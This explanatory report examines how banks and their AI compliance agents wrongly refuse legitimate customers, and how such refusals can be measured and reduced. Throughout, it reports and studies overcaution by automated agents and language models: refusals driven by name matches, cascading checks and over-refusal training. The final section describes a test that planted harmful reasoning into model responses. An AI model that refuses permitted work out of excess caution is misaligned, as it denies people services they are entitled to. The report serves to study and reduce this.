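The quality of markers also varies by firm. The ombudsman disagreed with TSB in more than half of the complaints about the bank's markers in both 2018–19 and 2019–20, according to Which?'s *Some banks wrongly closing customer accounts*. TSB said that incorrect judgments were highly exceptional and that it had acted on the ombudsman's guidance. When a bank files a marker wrongly, the mistake reaches hundreds of other firms. Better figures are hard to get. In June 2025 the UK's data regulator refused a request for statistics on the complaints it had received about Cifas markers (ICO's *IC-390844-H7K1* (2025)).

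Besides Cifas, the main databases of this kind include National Hunter and National SIRA, according to a law-firm article published by Chambers (2022). A customer may therefore have to make several requests to find out who holds a record about them.

### Could sharing leave fewer people out?

Hedden and Raghavan think critics have exaggerated the danger of monoculture. Suppose 90 firms each hire one person from 100 candidates. Ten people will be left without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. If they share one, the first firm takes the top candidate, the second takes the runner-up, and so on, so a rejection by one firm doesn't mean a rejection by all. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also concludes from its own model of a hiring market that monoculture poses no grave risk to overall welfare.

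Unlike an employer with a fixed number of jobs, a bank that accepts one customer usually still has room for the next, and it refuses anyone whose risk is above its threshold. Hedden and Raghavan accept that when every firm applies a fixed threshold, more people succeed if the firms use different algorithms. They set that case aside because it assumes that the number of jobs can grow, but this objection doesn't apply to bank accounts, since banks can open more of them.

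Their other arguments apply better to banks. One shared algorithm is easier to inspect for bias than dozens of different ones. A shared model could also combine many models and perform at least as well as they do separately. Hedden and Raghavan doubt whether this is practical, and the poor result of the 15-model vote suggests that simple pooling won't achieve that performance.

A shared model could also be much more accurate than separate checks. If four banks with poor, independent checks each refuse 20% of legitimate applicants, all four refuse 0.16% of them. One shared model that wrongly refuses 0.1% would leave fewer people with no bank, and would spare nearly everyone else from reapplying. If the banks' separate checks wrongly refuse only 3% each, but all four make half of those errors on the same people, 1.5% of legitimate applicants are refused by all four, and even a shared model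 that wrongly refuses 1% would be an improvement.

Sanctions screening may already be closer to that second situation, since banks check the same names against the same lists with similar software. In Huyut's test, the most lenient language model sent only a small fraction as many legitimate customers to an investigator as a fixed rule did. If banks all used the same rule, they would already flag the same people, so switching to that model would leave far fewer legitimate customers flagged at every bank. But any listed person the model wrongly cleared could then be accepted by every bank.

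Competition might help as well. If large banks turn away thousands of good customers, a specialist bank can profit by learning to check them properly. But the people other banks refuse are riskier on average. If one applicant in 1,000 is prohibited, and the large banks refuse 95% of prohibited applicants and 3% of legitimate ones, about 3.1% of the people they refuse are prohibited, which is about 30 times the share among all applicants.

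A specialist could still serve refused applicants profitably if it had a new check that catches 95% of the remaining prohibited applicants and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate ones. Of those who pass, 0.16% would be prohibited. If the specialist lost $50,000 on each prohibited customer it served, it would need to earn about $80 from each legitimate one, compared with $50 in the earlier example, and plenty of charities would pay the extra $30 for an account.

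This works only if the specialist's check is independent of the one that led to the refusal. A specialist that bought the same software and searched the same database would flag the same people again. The specialist would also need a correspondent bank willing to handle payments for customers everyone else had turned away, and correspondents have for years been dropping banks with riskier customers.

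### How concentrated are the suppliers?

There seem to be no public figures on how many banks' compliance agents run on the same model. The nearest figure is for a shared database. Middle East Eye's *London mosque launches legal case to be taken off terrorism database* reports that 49 of the world's 50 biggest banks used World-Check when the case began. In hiring, Bommasani and colleagues note that more than 60% of the hundred largest American companies used one supplier, HireVue, in 2023. Compliance software could become just as concentrated, but individual announcements, such as Goldman Sachs's choice of Claude, don't show market shares.

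The number of banks using the same model, data and settings would be a better guide to whether a refused person can go elsewhere than the number of suppliers or any one developer's market share. Two banks that use the same model may refuse different people if they give it different instructions, thresholds and documents, while banks with different models may refuse the same people because they rely on one database. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, exclusion was only slightly higher when firms used different models from one company than when they chose from several companies, but much higher when they all used exactly the same model.

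## How can wrongful refusals be counted when refused cases are never followed up?

A bank seldom finds out whether the people it refused were legitimate. To count its wrongful refusals, it has to test its checks on cases with known answers, investigate a sample of the people it refused, or accept some of them and see what happens.

### Why a bank's own records mislead it

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) describes this difficulty using bail decisions. A "label" is the true answer about a case, such as whether a defendant would fail to return to court, and we see it only if the judge releases the defendant. Because judges release the defendants they trust, the behaviour of those released is a poor guide to how the others would have behaved.

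An agent that learns from its own decisions can then reinforce its own caution. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves how severe this can be with an example in which every loan applicant would repay. A model scores applicants using one characteristic, which 10% of them have, and one adjustable weight. The lender accepts everyone if the weight is zero, but only the 10% if it is any higher. Because those 10% all repay, retraining on them pushes the weight to its maximum, and the model gives the other 90% the lowest likelihood of repayment its design allows. Retraining on all the applicants would have set the weight to zero.

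The example is artificial because the model has a single weight, so it can raise one group's score only by lowering the other's. A more flexible model might not go to that extreme, but it would still learn nothing about the people it refuses. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) describes the same loop in AI systems where one component decides which actions another may carry out. If the first component wrongly gives an action a low score, the action never runs, so the score is never corrected.

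A bank could make things worse by treating every past refusal as correct. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) compared ten ways to train a credit model, and the one that labelled every rejected applicant a bad risk gave the worst results overall.

Compliance differs from lending in two ways. A lender eventually learns which borrowers default, but a bank may never learn which customers launder money, so it lacks reliable labels even for the customers it accepts. However, many compliance refusals depend on facts that already exist, such as whether the charity's trustee is the man on the sanctions list, and an investigator can establish those facts without the bank accepting the customer.

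### Cases with known answers

The simplest method is to send the agents cases the tester knows are legitimate and count the refusals. A bank can do this before it deploys an agent, repeat it after every change, and run each case through the whole chain of checks. It can also include prohibited cases to see how many get through.

The accuracy of the result depends on which cases the test includes and whether they are labelled correctly. If a test contains few people with common names, thin files or relatives abroad, it will probably underestimate wrongful refusals. Huyut found that 21 supposedly listed customers had the wrong dates of birth. If 1% of the "legitimate" cases in a test are really prohibited, a perfect agent will appear to refuse 1% of legitimate customers.

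Testing an agent on real cases is more realistic, but it brings back the problem that refused cases were never followed up. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that the data for judging a new system come from the decision process that the system is supposed to improve. If a bank tests its agent only on customers whom staff once cleared, the test leaves out everyone the staff wrongly refused.

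Matched pairs are more informative about why an agent refuses. The two cases in a pair are identical except for one detail. If that detail is the decisive fact, the decision should change. For example, the agent should clear the trustee if his date of birth conflicts with the list entry and stop him if everything matches. If only the name differs, and no rule makes the name relevant, the decision should stay the same. The mortgage researchers made this second kind of comparison by changing only the names of people who had sent deposits.

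A tester can also check whether the agent's reasons change with the facts. Torres and colleagues altered small details of money-laundering alerts, such as a link to a high-risk business partner, and checked both the recommendation and the evidence cited for it. An agent that still cites a link after the tester removes it probably wasn't relying on that link. Their best system scored 0.76 out of 1 for changing its decisions and reasons coherently.

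Paired test cases can't give an overall rate of wrongful refusals, because they don't reflect how common each kind of case is. An agent that refused everyone would also pass every test in which the two cases differ only by name.

### A second look at real refusals

In the United States, every state already draws a random sample of refused claims for unemployment benefits each week and gives it to independent investigators, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025). Each year, a state must sample 150 refusals of each of three types: those based on past earnings, on why the person left their job, and on other conditions such as looking for work.

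The investigators interview people again and collect new evidence rather than relying only on the original file, according to *Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025). O'Rourke reports that between 9% and 19% of all refusals over the previous ten years were improper, meaning that the law and the facts entitled the worker to benefits. In 2023, 11.26% of the roughly 1.43 million refusals based on past earnings were improper, which comes to about 161,000 people.

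Mistakes in the samples were concentrated among earnings refusals where the state had reconsidered the claim but had not checked whether the worker qualified under an alternative earnings period. Investigators found 56% of these refusals improper. This group made up about 7% of the earnings refusals but accounted for more than a third of all the improper ones.

Auditing outcomes can give a very different result from auditing procedure. In California, 97% of earnings refusals contained an error, but only 26% were improper. Most of the errors involved a failure to follow the procedure for the alternative earnings period, and the worker usually would not have qualified anyway. A bank that checked only whether its agent had followed every step could greatly overstate the number of wrongful refusals, or understate it if the agent had correctly followed a bad policy.

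The investigator must ask whether the law allowed the bank to serve the customer, not whether the refusal followed the bank's policy. If the bank's policy is to drop every charity that works near conflict zones, a policy audit would count each of those refusals as correct. The American investigators have a narrower task because they examine only the type of reason the state originally gave.

A bank can sample different kinds of refusal at different rates, as long as it records the rates and corrects for them. For example, it could re-investigate 10% of the 8,000 people it refuses over name matches and half of the 400 it refuses for other reasons.

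| Reason for refusal | Refusals | Re-investigated | Found wrongful | Each one stands for | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name match | 8,000 | 800 | 40 | 10 | 400 |
| Other | 400 | 200 | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| All | 8,400 | 1,000 | 70 | | 460 |

The estimate is 460 wrongful refusals out of 8,400, or 5.5%. Without the correction, the bank would have reported 7%. *PinSieve* (2026) describes a content-checking system that uses the same weighting for the opposite error, missed violations. It estimates how many it missed by auditing a random share of the items it passed automatically.

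### Accepting some refused customers at random

When the facts at the time of the decision can't show whether a refusal was wrong, the most direct evidence comes from accepting some of the people the system would refuse. Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, approved 1,967 applications at random. Kozodoi and colleagues report that 66% of these loans went bad, compared with 39% of those it approved in the normal way.

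We can use these figures to estimate how many rejected applicants would have repaid. Kozodoi and colleagues say that Monedo historically accepted 20% to 40% of applicants. If the random sample represents all its applicants, between 16% and 27% of those it rejected would have repaid. That would mean the lender turned away between 28% and 64% of all the good borrowers who applied. These are rough estimates, and a lender breaks no rule when it declines a borrower who would have repaid. But they show that a good applicant can face a high chance of refusal even when most refusals are correct.

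About two-thirds of the loans went bad, so the evidence was expensive. A bank can't do the same with sanctions matches, because serving a listed person is illegal even if the bank picked them at random. It could randomly accept some low-risk customers it normally refuses for other reasons, such as small charities missing some optional documents. It would still have to do every check the law requires, and it could limit payment sizes and watch the accounts closely. A year without incident would be encouraging but would not prove that every customer was legitimate.

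Random acceptance provides information only about people who had some chance of being accepted. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes the same limit in statistical corrections, which usually give more weight to accepted people who resemble the refused ones. If the bank has never accepted anyone of a certain kind, there is nobody to give more weight to. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) finds that if reviewers also act on information missing from the records, the data can support only a range of possible answers.

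In Kozodoi and colleagues' tests on the Spanish loans, this kind of reweighting predicted a model's real performance no better overall than ignoring the rejected applicants. Using existing risk estimates to assign those applicants provisional outcomes worked much better. But this method could mislead a bank if its existing estimates come from the overcautious system it wants to examine.

Banks may be able to use differences in how strict their reviewers are. Suppose alerts go to reviewers at random, and a lenient reviewer refuses 2% of customers while a strict one refuses 10%. The lenient reviewer will accept many customers whom the strict one would have refused, and the bank can see how they turned out. Lakkaraju and colleagues' contraction method starts with the cases that the most lenient person accepted. It has a model refuse more of them until the refusal rate matches a stricter person's,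 then compares the bad outcomes among the remaining cases with those among the cases the stricter person accepted. *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2025) similarly uses the nearly random assignment of defendants to bail judges in New York City to correct for missing outcomes.

If a bank replaces its reviewers with one agent that applies the same threshold to everyone, it loses the variation in strictness between reviewers. It could restore some of that variation by applying a slightly more lenient threshold to randomly chosen low-risk cases.

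### What appeals can show

Appeals are the easiest evidence to get, but the people who appeal are not a random sample of those refused. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of American public health insurance for older people, insurers often require approval before treatment. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* found that patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of refusals and that 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part.

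As with complaints about fraud markers, the share of refusals that were mistaken probably lies between 9.3%, the share of all refusals that were overturned on appeal, and 80.7%, the share of appeals that succeeded. If we treat every successful appeal as proof of a mistake and assume nothing about the people who didn't appeal, the share could be anywhere from 9.3% to 97.8%. Even 9.3% may be too high if some appeals succeeded only because the doctor sent new documents.

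Appeals are still useful for finding particular faults and for showing how many mistakes get corrected. The unemployment programme reports a second rate that leaves out refusals corrected before the investigator finished. The gap between the two rates shows how much of the error had been corrected by then, either on appeal or by the state itself.

### Which figures to report

Four figures together would give a reasonable picture of a chain of compliance agents.

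| Figure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | Legitimate applicants who end up without the service because of any check, divided by all legitimate applicants |
| Wrongful refusals by group | The same calculation within each group, such as charities, migrants or people with transliterated names |
| Time to resolution | The time from the application or payment order to a final answer, for the typical case and for the slowest 5% |
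| Missed violations | Prohibited cases that pass every check, divided by all prohibited cases |

The first figure has to cover the whole chain, because wrongful refusals accumulate from one check to the next. It should also include people who gave up after repeated requests for documents. Otherwise a bank could improve its figure by asking for one more document instead of refusing. The time to resolution should include cases that are still open, or it will leave out the longest delays.

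The unemployment programme measures the share of refusals that are wrong, which differs from the share of legitimate applicants who are refused. To calculate the second from the first, a bank also needs to know how many legitimate applicants it accepted. It can usually use the total number of people it accepted as an estimate, since few of them are prohibited.

A bank that knows which group each person belongs to can compare acceptance rates between groups from its ordinary records, but those rates don't show whether the refusals were right. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) explains that a comparison based only on previously accepted people can misstate the real gap between groups. Filling in the missing outcomes with a model's predictions also distorts the comparison if the model makes more mistakes about one group. Test cases or re-investigated refusals avoid this problem.

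A report of wrongful refusals should also include missed violations, because an agent that approved everyone would have no wrongful refusals. Missed violations are hard to count in live data. At the hypothetical bank with a million customers, the check passed nearly 990,000, including five listed people, so an audit of 10,000 randomly chosen accepted customers would most likely find none of the five. Testing the agent on cases known to be prohibited gives a much more useful estimate of how often it misses violations.

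### Why the share of false alerts is a poor substitute

Banks often report the share of their alerts that are false, because they can calculate it from work they already do. That share can fall while wrongful refusals rise. At the hypothetical bank, 99.1% of alerts were false, but if reviewers release 99% of the 9,999 customers who were falsely flagged, the bank wrongly refuses only about 100 people. A second bank of the same size with only 1,000 alerts, 90% of them false, would wrongly refuse 900 people if it refused everyone it flagged.

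The share also depends on the base rate, so a bank with more criminals among its customers can look more accurate with the same software. A bank that closes all its charity accounts will have no more false alerts about charities, so de-risking would count as an improvement by this measure.

### How many cases are enough?

Suppose a bank believes that it wrongly refuses about 3% of legitimate applicants and wants to know the rate to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. The number of legitimate cases it needs is approximately

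n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

where p is the expected rate, d is the margin of error, and 1.96 is the standard multiplier for 95% confidence. This gives

1.96² × 0.03 × 0.97 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 1,120

Each group needs its own sample of this size, so a report on ten groups would take about 11,200 cases. Comparing two groups takes larger samples because both estimates are uncertain. With 1,120 cases in each group and rates near 3%, the difference between the two rates has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. The bank would need about 2,240 cases per group to reduce that margin to one point.

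Smaller samples can still detect large problems. The Department of Labor's letter includes an example report for a fictional state, in which 128 investigated refusals give an improper refusal rate of 11.55%, plus or minus about six points. A state could use a sample of that size to detect a problem, but not to tell whether a reform had cut the rate from 12% to 10%.

The formula assumes that the cases are independent and represent the bank's real applicants. Fifty versions of the same invented charity don't provide fifty independent results. If the test leaves out the customers who are hardest to judge, a larger sample won't correct for that.

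### Which stage caused the refusal?

Once a bank knows that a refusal was wrong, it needs to find which component caused it. Chaughule and colleagues do this by replacing one component's output with a neutral one and rerunning the rest of the case. If the final decision changes, it depended on that component. In their Bitcoin pipeline, a neutral judge gives no verdict, a neutral gate passes the verdict through unchanged, and a neutral rule never triggers.

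Suppose the charity's payment goes through three stages. A name screener flags the trustee, an identity check cancels the flag because his date of birth differs from the listed man's, and a country rule then refuses the payment because it is going to Lebanon.

| Run | Name screener | Identity check | Country rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Flags the trustee | Cancels the flag | Refuses | Refused |
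| Neutral name screener | No flag | Nothing to cancel | Refuses | Refused |
| Neutral identity check | Flags the trustee | Leaves the flag | Refuses | Refused |
| Neutral country rule | Flags the trustee | Cancels the flag | Does nothing | Paid |

The country rule caused this refusal. Someone reading the file might have blamed the name screener, because a possible sanctions match looks more serious than a destination country, and the bank might then have spent money on better matching software. The screener did make a mistake, but the identity check had already corrected it.

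Replacing one component at a time doesn't always show which components caused a refusal. If the bank had no date of birth for the trustee, the identity check could not cancel the flag, and the name screener and the country rule would each be enough to stop the payment. Neutralising only one of them would not release the payment, so the bank would have to neutralise both to see that they share responsibility.

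Chaughule and colleagues analyse a whole set of cases by trying every combination of working and neutral components and averaging the difference each component makes. In the original example, the credits for the refusal are 5/6 for the country rule, 1/3 for the name screener and −1/6 for the identity check, which add up to one. The screener gets some credit because it would have stopped the payment if both other components had been neutral, and the identity check's credit is negative because it can prevent a refusal. The average is useful for deciding which component to fix, but a charity asking why its payment failed needs the answer for its own case, which is the country rule.

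The bank must keep the evidence the same in each run and, as in tests for cascades, repeat the runs. It should also check that every component works. In Chaughule and colleagues' first runs, the software had cut off the judge's instructions, which made the judge seem to have no influence. When they repeated the test with the shorter limit, the judge returned no verdict in 70% of cases, whereas with the full instructions it always returned one.

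Asking another language model to read the logs is easier but much less reliable. Chaughule and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues, who collected failure records from 127 multi-agent systems. Language models identified the responsible agent in at most 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in 14.2%.

### Who could publish these figures?

A bank can measure its own checks, and a software supplier can publish test results for its agent, but neither can easily see what happens when a correspondent bank later stops the payment. To count refusals over the whole chain, the banks would have to share outcomes, or an outside body would have to follow test payments through all of them. A supervisor could also give the banks' systems the same legitimate test customers and measure how far their refusals overlap.

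No bank supervisor seems to publish the share of legitimate applicants who are wrongly refused. Authorities receive suspicious activity reports, which record what banks suspected. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority have also surveyed firms about how they use and monitor agents. Neither the reports nor the surveys show how many legitimate customers were turned away.

In Britain, the nearest regular figures come from the Financial Ombudsman Service. Its *Quarterly complaints data Q4 2025/26* reports 53,000 new complaints about financial products between January and March 2026, including 8,600 about current accounts, and gives the share upheld for each product. Complaints about current accounts cover much more than refusals and closures, and they have the same bias as other appeals. Slightly more than half of the ombudsman's cases took over three months to resolve, according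 to its *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year*.

American health insurers must now publish figures on the treatments they refuse to approve in advance. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* found that insurers refused 12% of standard requests in Medicare Advantage and 18% in the marketplaces where people buy their own insurance. But the published totals don't show which services the insurers refused, and nobody can tell how many refusals were wrong without independent investigation. The unemployment programme comes much closer to what banks would need, because every state must take part and the investigators gather their own evidence.

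## Which changes to the agents reduce wrongful refusals?

A bank that knows which stage causes its wrongful refusals can change that stage. Helping the agents tell legitimate customers from prohibited ones, or giving them an alternative to refusing doubtful cases, is better than making them more lenient, which would also let more prohibited customers through. Most of the evidence for these changes comes from outside compliance, and no published experiment seems to have tried them on a whole chain of compliance agents.

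### Passing on evidence instead of verdicts

An agent that receives only a verdict, such as "high risk", can't tell whether the verdict rests on three facts or on one name match counted three times. The earlier agent could instead pass on each piece of evidence with its original source. In the case of the charity's trustee, the record would show that the screening alert, the investigator's note and the raised risk rating all come from one similar name.

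In *LaunderBench*, Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) tested how much such a record helps. They built 100 sets of web pages about invented subjects, in which every page repeats a claim that goes back to one weak source. In one set, the pages give 1204 as the founding date of a fictional town, and all depend on a forum post whose anonymous author was guessing. False allegations about a bank's customer can spread through the press in the same way. Another 96 sets contain at least two independent records supporting the claim.

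When the researchers asked GPT-4o directly, it recognised 97 of the 100 weak claims as weak or circular. But it often left that judgement out when it wrote a summary for a next step that couldn't see the pages.

| What the next step received | Weak claims it treated as established, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o's summary | 76 |
| GPT-4o's summary and its label for the source | 3 |
| A summary and label from Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 |

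With Opus's labels, four cheaper models accepted none of 400 weak claims and still accepted all 384 well-supported ones. If this carried over to compliance, a bank would have fewer false suspicions without losing any real ones. The risk is that every later agent then depends on one label. When a less reliable model wrote the labels, the later models followed a wrong label in 159 of 164 cases.

Giving the model a plain conclusion also worked better than giving it raw detail. GPT-4o-mini still accepted 22 of 30 weak claims when it had a full map of which pages cited which, but none when it had a label for the type of source. A compliance agent may likewise need the sentence "all three warnings rest on one name match" as well as the file.

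Telling each agent to count every source once would be simpler, but Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) found in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* that this can backfire. They gave models six reports, three from each of two sources, and asked for the probability that a statement was true. Each report was 65% likely to be right. The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5 more accurate when the reports from a source were exact copies, but less accurate when they shared a source but made independent errors. In the second case, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost exactly right without the instruction, but had a typical error of about 21 percentage points with it because both followed it faithfully. Starting from even odds, three independent reports that agree justify 86% confidence, while one report justifies only 65%.

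The same mistake could hurt a legitimate customer. Suppose the trustee's passport gives a date of birth, a birthplace and a nationality that all differ from those in the sanctions entry. These are three reasons to clear him, but an agent that treats the passport as a single piece of evidence would count only one.

A bank also has to check that each handover preserves the sources. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes an automatic test of whether an agent's output keeps the source, evidence, level of support and history that the agent received. The test can detect a lost source but not a false one. According to the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), no existing benchmark follows evidence through a complete chain. A record of sources also cannot undo the influence of an early risk score on what an investigating agent looks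 for. That influence is why hiding the score failed in the Bitcoin pipeline.

### Stating the cost of both errors

A bank can tell its agent what each kind of error costs and set the refusal threshold from those figures. It can use the same method to decide when to involve a person. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a case study in environmental monitoring, calculates the cost of involving a person by adding the price of a review to the expected cost of the reviewer's mistakes.

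Suppose a wrongful refusal costs $1,000, serving a prohibited customer costs $50,000, a review costs $100, and reviewers are right 95% of the time. For a customer whose chance of being prohibited is p, the expected cost of a review is

100 + 0.05 × [p × 50,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000]

Clearing the customer costs p × 50,000 on average, and refusing costs (1 − p) × 1,000. The cheapest policy is to clear customers when p is below about 0.3%, send them to a reviewer when p is between 0.3% and 25%, and refuse the rest. Without a reviewer, the agent would refuse every customer with p above 2%.

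If the bank counts only the $50 it would have earned from a wrongly refused customer, it never pays for a review, because a review costs at least $100. Letting the agent refer cases therefore gains the bank nothing unless it puts a realistic price on wrongful refusals.

Reviewers also have to be more accurate than the agent on the cases they receive. In the environmental study, the predicted break-even point was about 93% accuracy, below which reviewers would have made the results worse.

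These calculations need a trustworthy estimate of p, and *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen without one. It simulates Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, with software that scores each payment for fraud and a rule that blocks payments with the highest scores. With a good scoring model, the rule and its reviewers wrongly stopped about 400 legitimate payments in 20 days. Adding heavy noise to the scores pushed so many payments to the maximum score that the rule blocked about 423,000 legitimate ones. Fraud and wrongful blocks together then cost about ten times as much as blocking nothing.

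A bank can guard against this by letting the agent decide alone only where recent evidence supports doing so. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) proposes this for fraud teams, with randomised audits supplying the evidence. Human analysts still handle cases in score ranges that lack enough recent audit results, so the protection takes staff time.

### Something between approval and refusal

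An agent could ask for the one fact most likely to settle the case. If the correspondent bank has only the trustee's name, his date of birth might be enough to clear him, while a general request for "further documents" might make the charity give up. The system that Torres and colleagues built for money-laundering alerts is suited to this because it lists supporting, contradicting and missing evidence separately and can recommend a request for the missing information. It was tested on synthetic data, so the test did not include requests to real customers.

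The bank could also accept a doubtful customer but limit the size of their payments. In the earlier example, a bank that earned $50 and risked $50,000 refused anyone with more than a 0.1% chance of being prohibited. If a limit cut the possible loss to $5,000, the threshold would rise to about 1%. The limit would let some small illicit payments through, and it might not help a charity that has to send £6,000 at once. It also would not help with a possible sanctions match, because a bank may not serve a listed person even with small sums.

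### How a long queue becomes a refusal

Sending a case to a person helps only if the person reaches it in time. Suppose an agent refers 600 payments a day to a team that can review 500. The backlog grows by 100 a day, so after 25 working days 2,500 payments are waiting and a new one waits five days. If the bank cancels any payment it hasn't reviewed within five days, from then on it will cancel about 100 a day without review.

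Suppose 99% of the referred payments are legitimate and reviewers wrongly refuse 1% of the legitimate ones they see. The reviewers then wrongly refuse about five payments a day, while another 99 are wrongly refused in the queue. The bank's records might list all 99 as "sent for human review".

Very short deadlines can lead to wrongful refusals. Euro instant payments must arrive within ten seconds, which leaves no time for a person to look at an alert. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) named rejections caused by false sanctions hits as one reason for the slow spread of these payments. Oliver Wyman's *Managing Risk And Reward In Instant Payments Regulation* cites EU figures that up to 10% of transactions were rejected, 99.8% of them because of false hits. Those figures describe the older practice of screening each payment, which EU firms have had to move away from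 since January 2025 for certain instant transfers within the EU, according to Hogan Lovells' *The Instant Payment Regulation and EU restricted party screening*.

In Brazil, a bank may hold a suspicious Pix payment for 30 minutes by day or 60 at night. Missing this deadline has the opposite effect, since in the simulation a payment goes through if nobody has reviewed it in time. With six analysts spread evenly over the day, 52% of alerts expired unreviewed. When Zeimarani and colleagues moved the same number of hours to the busiest times, only 2% expired. With half the team, 77% expired, and wrongful refusals fell from about 400 to 127 because analysts reached fewer cases. At a bank that cancels payments when their alerts expire, the same shortage would have sharply increased wrongful refusals.

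Better scheduling needs no extra hours, so a bank should try it first. If the team is still too small, the agent can refer fewer cases as the queue grows. In the simulation with half the team, such a rule cut the share of alerts that expired from 77% to 12% and lost about as much money to fraud as the fixed rule did. With a full team, it lost more, 22% of the money at risk compared with 12%. The fixed rule could also block payments without a review, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adjusting referrals to the queue. All these results depend on assumptions about how fast and accurately analysts work.

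*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues for a firm cap on how many cases reach reviewers, so that an overload forces an open decision about priorities instead of quietly lowering the quality of review. The bank would still have to decide what to do with cases above the cap, and refusing them would protect the reviewers but not the customers.

### Two models with opposed roles

A bank can have people review only the cases on which two models disagree. OpenSanctions, which publishes a database of sanctioned people and politicians, has been using this method in 2026 to find duplicate entries in its own data. According to its *How LLMs are changing screening*, conventional software first picks out two records that may describe the same person. One language model, acting as an analyst, decides whether they do. Another, acting as a senior reviewer, looks for reasons not to trust that decision. If the models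 disagree, a person decides.

In one case, two records shared a Chinese politician's name, birth month and ethnicity, and the analyst model proposed to merge them. The reviewer model objected because one record placed him in the Ningxia delegation to the National People's Congress and the other in the Gansu delegation, so the pair went to a person. In another case, the model correctly kept apart two Austrian records with a similarity score of 0.97, one for a deputy councillor in Schlins and the other for a deputy councillor in Schruns, a different village. Models still make mistakes, and some have had trouble recognising that a defence minister could later become prime minister.

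OpenSanctions gives examples but no error rates, and it uses the method on lists, not bank customers. A bank that copied the method would have to choose which decisions the reviewer model challenges. A reviewer that looks only for reasons not to clear people would send more legitimate customers to the queue, so to reduce wrongful refusals it also has to look for reasons not to refuse them.

The method works only if the two models make different mistakes. Suppose each wrongly flags 10% of legitimate customers and misses 5% of prohibited ones. The bank refuses a customer if both flag them, clears a customer if neither does, and sends disagreements to a person.

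| Outcome | Both models make the same errors | Their errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate customers refused without review | 10% | 1% |
| Legitimate customers sent to a person | 0% | 18% |
| Prohibited customers cleared without review | 5% | 0.25% |
| Prohibited customers sent to a person | 0% | 9.5% |

If two copies of a model always agree, the second adds nothing. Independent models reduce both kinds of error, but a person then has to review 18% of legitimate customers, which could create a queue so long that some of them are in effect refused.

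Real models fall between these extremes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how often nine models erred on the same items and found an average correlation of 0.39. The number of independent votes that k such models are worth is approximately

k ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × correlation]

For nine models this gives about 2.2 votes. Two models with the same correlation are worth 1.4 votes, and two identical copies are worth one. Given what Kim and colleagues found, a bank should avoid pairs that share a developer or a base architecture. It may even gain from pairing a model with a less accurate one. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives an example in which a mixed group averaging 72% accuracy answers correctly, while a group averaging 81%, mostly GPT models, shares one mistake.

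Different models can still make the same error if they read the same file. Kurni (2026) points out in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* that a large majority may then reflect a single mistake. The two models would agree on the error, and the case would never reach a person.

The test for disagreement also matters. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026), an agent gave the right verdict in only 39 of 60 fraud cases. The researchers then tried a rule that sent a case to a person if the agent asked for human review or contradicted a conventional classifier whose score was clearly high or low. The rule flagged only two cases, so at least 19 of the 21 wrong verdicts would have gone through without review.

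### Training models to refuse less

A developer can also train the model itself to separate harmful requests from harmless ones that look similar. Two methods from 2026 try to do this without making the model more willing to help with harmful requests.

In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) reward a model's reasoning and final answer separately. When a request is harmful, the model earns one reward for exploring harmful ideas in its reasoning and another for giving a safe final answer. The aim is for the model to think through what a request could mean before it decides, instead of refusing at the first alarming word. A separate part of the training rewards the model for helping with harmless requests.

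Their model scored 0.930 on a measure that combines resistance to attacks with willingness to answer harmless requests, compared with 0.892 when the reward depended only on the final result. The combined measure penalizes lopsided models only lightly, since one that refused everything would still score 0.71. A test in which the researchers planted harmful reasoning at the start of the model's response gives more convincing evidence. On one set of harmful requests, the model's average safety score in this test was 0.90, compared with 0.87 for the model trained on results alone.

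Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, add a step called contrastive refinement before ordinary safety training. They found that models represent a question such as how to kill a Python process (a running program) much as they represent a question about violence, so teaching a model to refuse the violent request makes it refuse the harmless one too. Contrastive refinement trains the model to make its internal representations of the two kinds of request less similar.

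The table averages results on four sets of harmless but alarming requests. It leaves out a fifth set, which the researchers had used in training.

| Model | Harmless requests refused: usual training | With refinement | Harmful requests answered unsafely: usual training | With refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 23% | 12% | 28% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28% | 12% | 5% | 6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18% | 9% | 7% | 9% |

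Wrongful refusals fell by about half or more in all three models. The smallest model also became safer, but the other two gave slightly more unsafe answers. Llama's rate of unsafe answers rose from 7% to 9%, which is small in absolute terms but a relative increase of over a quarter. Llama also lost a few points on some tests of general knowledge.

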